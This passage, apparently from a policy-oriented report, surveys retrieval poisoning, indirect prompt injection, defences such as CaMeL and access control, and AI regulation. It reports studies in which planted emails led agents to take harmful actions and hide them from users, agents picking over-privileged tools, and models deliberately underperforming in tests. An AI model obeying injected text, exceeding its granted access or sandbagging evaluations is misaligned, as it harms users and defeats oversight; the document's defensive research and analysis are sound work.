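An attacker who can add documents to a collection can change a model's answers without having access to the model. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reported that five planted texts per question, in a database of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. Search ranks passages by relevance, not truth, so a false passage can outrank accurate ones.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested defences with Llama-3-8B on 100 questions. With one planted passage, the model endorsed the false answer 35 times. TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, cut this to 11. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised it to 61.

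A common scoring method, which counts every answer containing the false phrase, would have hidden the filter's benefit because the count was 60 with or without the filter. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 answers that the filter had apparently made worse and found that 14 mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it.

They also tested a detector that makes the system abstain when the search scores look suspicious. It caught 59 of 60 false answers with one planted passage in the context, but none with five. Earlier work cited in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 13 poisoning methods and seven defences, and found that combining defences worked better than using one but still left some risk.

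Tracking provenance helps protect a system even when it can't detect false text. The system records who wrote each passage and keeps that record as documents are split, searched and used in answers. The shop could then answer questions about refund limits using only documents that its policy team had approved. A false page elsewhere in the files wouldn't reach the model unless the attacker got into the policy team's account.

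### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker can also try to control what the assistant does through prompt injection, which means placing text in a document, email or web page that a model treats as an instruction. The employee's request and Norland's email reach the model as a single stream of tokens, and developers have no reliable way to make the model follow the request while ignoring any instructions in the email.

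*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attempt usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails. A planted marketing email could make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

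Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Participants eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. They could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, so real attackers would usually find it harder.

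Commercial products have had the same weakness. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a flaw that let an attacker extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single crafted email, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft has fixed it, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns about any system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, as the shop's assistant does.

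### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers have tried adding warnings to prompts, training models on known attacks and filtering suspicious text. Many of these defences did well in their original tests but failed against attacks designed specifically for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two prompting defences had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

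Newer models resist prompt injection better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 agents that share notes and learn from each other's attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, it tried to make a model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. Because the tool was harmless, a model couldn't pass just by recognising something dangerous. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which all the attacker's attempts failed.

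| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | Full budget of 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

The attacking agents in these runs also used Gemini 4 Argon. When any of three weaker Gemini models was the attacker, Argon resisted for 150 attempts in every scenario. A model that withstands today's attackers may therefore fail against stronger ones.

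Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google places around its models, so the table doesn't describe the finished products. In a smaller test with those defences on, the attacker still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The team concludes that developers shouldn't rely on making the model more resistant, and should add defences in the rest of the system.

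### Private documents and powerful tools

Safeguards for private documents can also fail without an attacker. In January 2026, a bug caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise emails labelled confidential, despite settings meant to prevent it, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*. In a statement quoted by WFMD, Microsoft said that users had written these emails themselves and that the emails were in their own Drafts and Sent folders. The incident is therefore better evidence that a safeguard failed than that confidential information reached unauthorised people.

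Keeping information private is harder when an assistant writes to outsiders. The employee may be allowed to read the shop's supplier prices, but Norland isn't. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) uses an email assistant as an example and argues for strict, deterministic access control, in which fixed rules decide who can see what. For the Norland reply, the search should return only documents that both the employee and Norland may read. Telling the model to keep prices secret isn't enough, because a planted instruction could override that.

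Access rights also have to carry over when data is added to indexes and knowledge graphs. A graph may link a public product page to a confidential contract, so permission to read the first document shouldn't give access to the second. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that checks permission at every link, and notes that such controls often reduce speed, usefulness or search quality.

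Tools also need limits, because models don't reliably follow least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its job requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents in eight domains and found that they commonly chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough. Temporary tool failures made this worse, and prompt instructions then helped only a little. In *FORTIS* (2026), models tended to choose tools that needed fewer inputs. For requests that covered several items, they also used tools with broad access when repeated calls to a narrower tool would have worked.

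Training can reduce this habit, but a system builder can also restrict what the assistant is able to do. The shop could give its assistant a tool that writes only to existing customers and can't attach files, or one that only saves drafts. The assistant can answer Norland without being able to delete or forward the employee's mail.

### How CaMeL separates reading from acting

A stricter design keeps the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds checks on the data that passes between them, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. It would handle the employee's request like this:

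1. A planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, looks up the limit and sends the reply.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. A reading model extracts Norland's address from the email and the limit from the policy. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email can't make it send or delete anything.
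4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address carries a tag showing that it came from the email, and the limit keeps the policy's access rights.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the company's rules. If the address belongs to a known customer and customers may read the policy, the reply goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee.

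The tags fix a flaw in the original two-model design. In that design, a planted instruction can't change the plan, but it can make the reading model return the attacker's address, and nothing then stops the reply from going there. Willison, who proposed the design, accepts this criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Tags can also miss leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that information can escape through the choice of action. Suppose a plan sends "yes" if some private notes contain approval for a discount and "no" if they don't. Neither word is copied from the notes, so a system whose tags only track copied data would allow both messages, but the recipient would learn whether the discount was approved.

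CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that a reply is true. An injection can still change the content of an email, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes about similar designs. If the refund policy is out of date, CaMeL will send the intended customer the wrong limit.

### What the separation costs

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. They attribute many of the failures to rules that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. CaMeL's security measures don't account for all of the failures, since an unprotected agent fails some tasks too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable and reports that it stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

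Using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and someone has to write and maintain the rules. Tallam and Miller suggest requiring full checks and approval only for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the company, with lighter checks for the rest. Fewer approval requests could also make the system safer, because people who see too many start to accept them without reading. The design doesn't fit some requests, such as "Do whatever Norland's email asks", because the plan would have to come from the untrusted text.

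CaMeL applies its rules only when the program reaches each tool call, so a plan can fail near the end after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If it rejects the plan, it returns the reason so the planning model can try again.

The separation hinders agents more when they operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model has to prepare for anything that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote programs with about 40 branches on average. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the separation, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

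The paper also reports a 19% improvement for a small open-weight model, but this seems to compare three attempts with one. On the first attempt, that model completed 51 of 339 automatically scored tasks with the separation and about 60 without it.

Attackers couldn't add actions to these plans, but they could use deceptive images and pop-ups to steer the agent onto a harmful branch already in the plan. Checks by a second model didn't reliably stop these attacks.

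### Does a weaker model make these failures likelier?

Smaller models are sometimes more likely to follow instructions injected into documents, but a model's size or general ability is a poor guide to its risk. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models on injections from real web pages. When the pages reached the models as plain text, small models followed 8.0% of the injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for other groups of models. With raw web code, models often failed before giving a usable answer, which made them look safer than they were.

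In the public competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. But across all the models tested, the link between scores on a hard science exam and resistance to attack was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

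In other experiments, vulnerability did not fall steadily as model size increased, and sometimes it rose, so training probably matters more than size. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 42.5% against the 14-billion-parameter version, but only 27.1% against Llama-3.1-8B. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable when ranking search results, although the smallest Qwen3 model did worst under one attack. Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on how often outdated documents spoiled an answer.

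System design can also determine where a weak model is acceptable. Foerster and colleagues paired their planning set-up with three very different models for reading the screen. On the same 60 tasks, success within five attempts varied only from 65.0% to 68.3%, whereas changing the planning model made a large difference. A company could therefore use a strong cloud model to plan and a small local model to read private documents, so the cloud provider would never see them. A weak reading model may still extract the wrong refund limit, but it can't initiate an action such as emailing the customer database to someone.

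### Remedies that hold whatever the model does

Caution prompts, safety training and notes about expired advice all depend on the model responding as intended. Ordinary software can enforce other limits even if an attacker controls everything the model writes:

| Remedy | What the model can't do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Apply access rights before the search | Reveal a document it never received | Someone gives a file the wrong access rights |
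| Allow links only to pages the agent opened | Invent a link | The page doesn't support the claim |
| Restrict the email tool to existing customers | Write to a stranger | A customer receives false information |
| Fix the plan before reading untrusted text | Add an action to the plan | False data changes a value or selects a bad branch |
| Check source and reader tags before each action | Send tagged data to someone the rules exclude | The rules are wrong, or a tired employee approves a bad request |

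These guarantees depend on the code that enforces them, and the Copilot bug shows that such code can fail. Builders can test it by replacing the model with a script that requests every forbidden document and action. If any request succeeds, protection depended on the model not making that request.

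## Who should test, and answer for, a system assembled from parts?

The business that sets up an assistant decides which files the assistant can search and where it can send email, but another company trained the model. Most rules for advanced AI make the company that trained the model responsible for testing. They rely mainly on training-compute thresholds, access restrictions and tests before release.

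### Training-compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. The model in the example would be above the EU threshold but well below the one in the two state laws.

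Many leading models would too. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which attributes the figure to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this includes training after the initial text-prediction stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

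If some of Anthropic's models fell below SB 53's training-compute threshold, the company would still be a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the models below it, even those that advanced the state of the art.

Lowering the threshold would bring in more companies. An Anthropic-drafted bill circulating in Congress sets it at 10²⁵, and the investor David Sacks objects that the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

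Thresholds on training compute don't include what a scaffold adds. If a scaffold gave the example model a tenfold compute-equivalent gain on some task, the model would perform that task as if its training had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but its compute for legal purposes would still be 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Another proposed measure has a similar weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902), so a limit on loss would have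 stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored lower on a capability index (137 compared with 149).

### Restricting access

A developer can also keep a model on its own servers and choose who uses it. It can then watch for misuse and withdraw the model, which nobody can do once the parameters are public.

How much harm restricting access prevents depends on who has an alternative. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the wait for an adequate substitute as random, with a constant rate λ for each group, so the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Its baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year of restriction, 39% of the attackers would still lack the capability, compared with 50% of the defenders.

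These rates are assumptions, and the result doesn't imply that developers should release everything. Casual attackers have few substitutes, so restriction hinders them most, and a public release can't be undone. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

A good scaffold can shorten the wait by making a weaker model an adequate substitute. Commey notes that a model that can replace a stronger one for finding flaws may not be able to replace it for breaking into a network unaided. The evidence on cheap models in the earlier section on software flaws fits this.

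Competing developers can also shorten the time gained by restricting a model. Riegler and colleagues report that about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published results for another developer's model. That model scored 71.4% on expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos, and completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions gain time, but argue that they gain less time than the policy debate assumes.

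### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned the models off for every customer to make sure it complied, although the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains.

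Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Riegler and colleagues report that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws looked simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

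The government lifted the directive on 30 June. Researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". The company also had to meet conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity.

Riegler and colleagues see this as a case where a finding about a system led to a restriction on a model. The government's information concerned a model with a particular prompt, codebase and task. To judge how serious the finding was, someone would have had to give other public models the same code and instructions, and there was no agreed way to score the difference.

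The case only partly supports their argument. The method used a simple request and no elaborate scaffold, so officials could reasonably have attributed most of the ability to the model. The account of what prompted the directive also comes from Anthropic, not the government.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much capability a jailbreak adds and how broadly, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool in an equivalent scaffold can get the same result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. If this scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued over the result of a defined test.

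### Tests before release

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test in which novices simulate the steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Many developers specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous to release without strong safeguards.

Such a test can show that a model has an ability, but it can't rule one out. Let B(m, h) be the true success rate of model m in scaffold h, and let S be the set of scaffolds the evaluator tries. Then

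max over h in S of B(m, h) ≤ max over all h of B(m, h).

The left side is the most the evaluator can find, and the right side is the most anyone could get from the model. The gap can be large: Riegler and colleagues cite an 89-task benchmark on which the same model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. An evaluator who used only the worst scaffold would have underestimated the model's pass rate by a factor of four.

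More testing before release narrows the gap. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low elicitation, where nobody has optimised the agent, and high elicitation, where developers have improved its scaffold, tools and prompts. But evaluators cannot test a scaffold that has not been invented yet, or a document collection that a customer will connect later. Some models can also deliberately underperform during tests.

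Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty is also the best argument for restricting access. If a developer can't tell what others will get out of a model, limiting who can use it is a reasonable precaution.

### Models, systems and roles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, the finished products built on them. It gives duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work.

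| Who | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A company that trains a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Model provider | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks. In force since August 2025, and enforceable by the Commission since August 2026 |
| A company that sells software for ranking job applicants | Provider of a high-risk system | Make the system accurate, robust and secure, from December 2027 |
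| An employer that uses this software | Deployer | Follow the instructions and supervise its use, from December 2027 |
| The online shop that builds a refund assistant for its staff | Probably provider and deployer of an ordinary system | Few testing duties |
| A team that builds a scaffold to measure how well a model can hack | Disputed | None written for this purpose |

The December 2027 date covers a list of sensitive uses such as hiring. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date is August 2028. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus pushed both dates back.

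Under the Act, responsibility can move. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or starts using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. If the shop started using its assistant to rank job applicants, it could take on a provider's duties without changing the model.

Under the Commission's guidance of July 2025, a company that modifies a model also becomes its provider if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Building a scaffold takes no training compute, so a scaffold builder never reaches this limit.

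Riegler and colleagues conclude that the system builder, or "harness assembler", has no clear place in the Act. They give three reasons:

- Someone who builds a scaffold for internal tests may never put it on the market or into service.
- The rule on modification presupposes a high-risk system that is already on the market, and a general-purpose open-weight model may not count as one.
- The duties that pass from a model's developer to companies building on it are mostly about sharing information, not testing for dangerous abilities.

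The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, but the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which may cover some test scaffolds. The third reason is the strongest. The shop fits the definition of a provider well enough, but the Act places few testing duties on providers of ordinary systems, so for most commercial products the gap is due more to these limited duties than to the definitions.

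Other EU laws come closer to what Riegler and colleagues want. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must check the components it builds into a product, including free software, and remains responsible for the security of the whole product. The revised Product Liability Directive can treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

### State and federal rules in the United States

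The state laws apply to the companies that train the largest models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims.

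| Law | Whom it covers | Some of its duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
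| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit requirement comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company that builds a scaffold around someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, no matter how capable the resulting system is.

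SB 53 can also miss incidents that involve a frontier developer. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover a hack by OpenAI's AI. State senator Scott Wiener called it a mistake to settle for a narrower law than the one Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

Two newer California laws mention systems as well as models. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess both, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both laws set rules for assessors, which is different from requiring every system builder to hire one.

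In November 2026, a state report recommended going further by having licensed assessors test advanced models throughout their development and use, and by letting officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These duties would again fall on large developers. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law yet and that the legislature returns on 7 December.

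Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. That could help someone an agent has injured, but it could also make the developer pay for a risk that a system builder created by giving the agent too much access.

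### Developer, system builder or both

The practical case for regulating developers is that there are few of them. A regulator can inspect a handful of companies with large data centres, but not everyone who writes a scaffold. Wiblin adds that these companies couldn't move their researchers out of California within a few months to avoid its rules. Developers also have most of the technical expertise, and those that host their models can monitor use and withdraw access.

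Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to have stronger duties. InfoCom's Greek report on his proposal, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), describes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, covering internal use as well as public release. Companies would remain liable for harm under ordinary law even if they followed the safety rules.

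Enforcement becomes harder if strong models take less compute to train, because more companies can then build them. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and guesses that a model like Fable 5 might still take about 10²⁶ operations with the latest training methods.

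The argument for putting duties on system builders is that they control what the system can do. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever shapes a system and can foresee its behaviour should assess it. They draw on earlier work on AI supply chains, which found that each company sees little beyond its immediate suppliers and customers. The developer of the shop's model doesn't know that the email tool accepts any address, but the shop does and can change that in an afternoon.

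Their proposal would apply only to people who report or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators and buyers, and would require them to say which part of a system produced a result. It wouldn't settle who pays for harm. They accept that attackers would ignore it, so they still want restrictions on models.

The evidence best supports a shared duty, provided each party answers for what it can change. If the assistant emails a private file to a stranger because of an instruction hidden in a message, the developer might have prevented it by training the model to resist such instructions better, and the shop might have prevented it by restricting the tool. A developer of an open-weight model has fewer chances to fix problems after release, so it should test more thoroughly beforehand.

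The shared approach could leave each party blaming the other, and small firms may lack the skill to run serious tests. Regulators could base the requirements on how much harm a system could do, with a short checklist for a refund assistant and an independent assessment for a system that can move money or search for security flaws.

Someone also has to make sure assessors are independent. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The state's report suggests officials could assign auditors so that companies don't choose their own.

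### What a system-level test should state

Readers need enough detail to know which system a test result describes, no matter who ran the test. The right-hand column gives hypothetical entries for the shop's assistant.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, any compression, safeguards on or off | A 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, uncompressed |
| Scaffold | Version, context rules, retries, checks, when it stops | Version 3.2, one retry, stops after 20 steps |
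| Tools and documents | What each tool can do, which files, date of the index | Read policies, email existing customers, indexed 1 December |
| Budget | Tokens, time, money and number of attempts | 200,000 tokens and five attempts per task |
| Elicitation effort | Who tuned the system, for how long, on which tasks | Two engineers, one week, separate practice tasks |
| Scoring | What counts as success or harm, and who judged | A file reaches an outsider, confirmed from the email log |

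Zhang and colleagues show that the scaffold matters even in ordinary comparisons of models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. A reader who saw only the model names could attribute the scaffold's contribution to the model.

Gundlach and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison between models. In a locked test, every model uses the same named scaffold. In a factorial test, every model runs in every scaffold, which also shows how models and scaffolds interact but takes far more runs. Testing five models in five scaffolds, with three repeats of each pairing, takes 75 runs of the benchmark. For a single system, they recommend testing in the scaffold people will use. If the aim is to find the model's maximum ability, they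 recommend trying several scaffolds and reporting the best result.

The scoring method can change the result just as much. Riegler and colleagues had a group of small models generate 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Judging models classified 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40.0% of those on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read the replies to these successful attacks and found that 45.8% of all the attacks on GPT-4o had produced usable harmful content, while none of those on Claude had. A buyer who rejected any model with an attack success rate above 30% would have rejected both models using the judging models' scores, but only GPT-4o using the researcher's.

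The zero depends on one person's reading, and nobody recorded the individual decisions. Two automated graders that scored every reply put Claude at 4.9% and 11.6%, and GPT-4o at about 43%. The gap between the models is real, but its size depends on what counts as harm. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust against attack without defining how to measure this, so regulators will also have to decide what counts as harm.

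A test report should also list the changes that would make it out of date, because its result applies only to the system tested. The shop should test again when it changes the model, adds a tool or connects a new collection of files, since Gringras's results show that a scaffold can alter safety scores even without new tools or documents. Developers should retest their models when someone publishes a much better scaffold, because the earlier result may still be correct for the old system but no longer describes what people can do with the model.

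### Keeping scaffolds secure

If a scaffold can add dangerous abilities, it may need protection from theft, as a model's parameters do. Gundlach and colleagues note that companies discuss protecting scaffolds much less than protecting parameters, although the scaffold behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026.

A leaked scaffold can do more damage if it works with many models, because it could improve all of them. A scaffold closely tuned to one model loses much of its value without that model, so a thief would need both. An owner can reduce the risk by making the scaffold depend on outside services that only authorised users can reach.

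Detailed test reports can help attackers too, especially if they include a working scaffold for finding security flaws. Riegler and colleagues favour open scaffolds because outsiders can then check developers' claims, but they admit that publication also spreads the ability to attack. One compromise is to publish the entries in the table above and give the code only to independent assessors. Outsiders couldn't then repeat the test, so they would have to trust the assessors.
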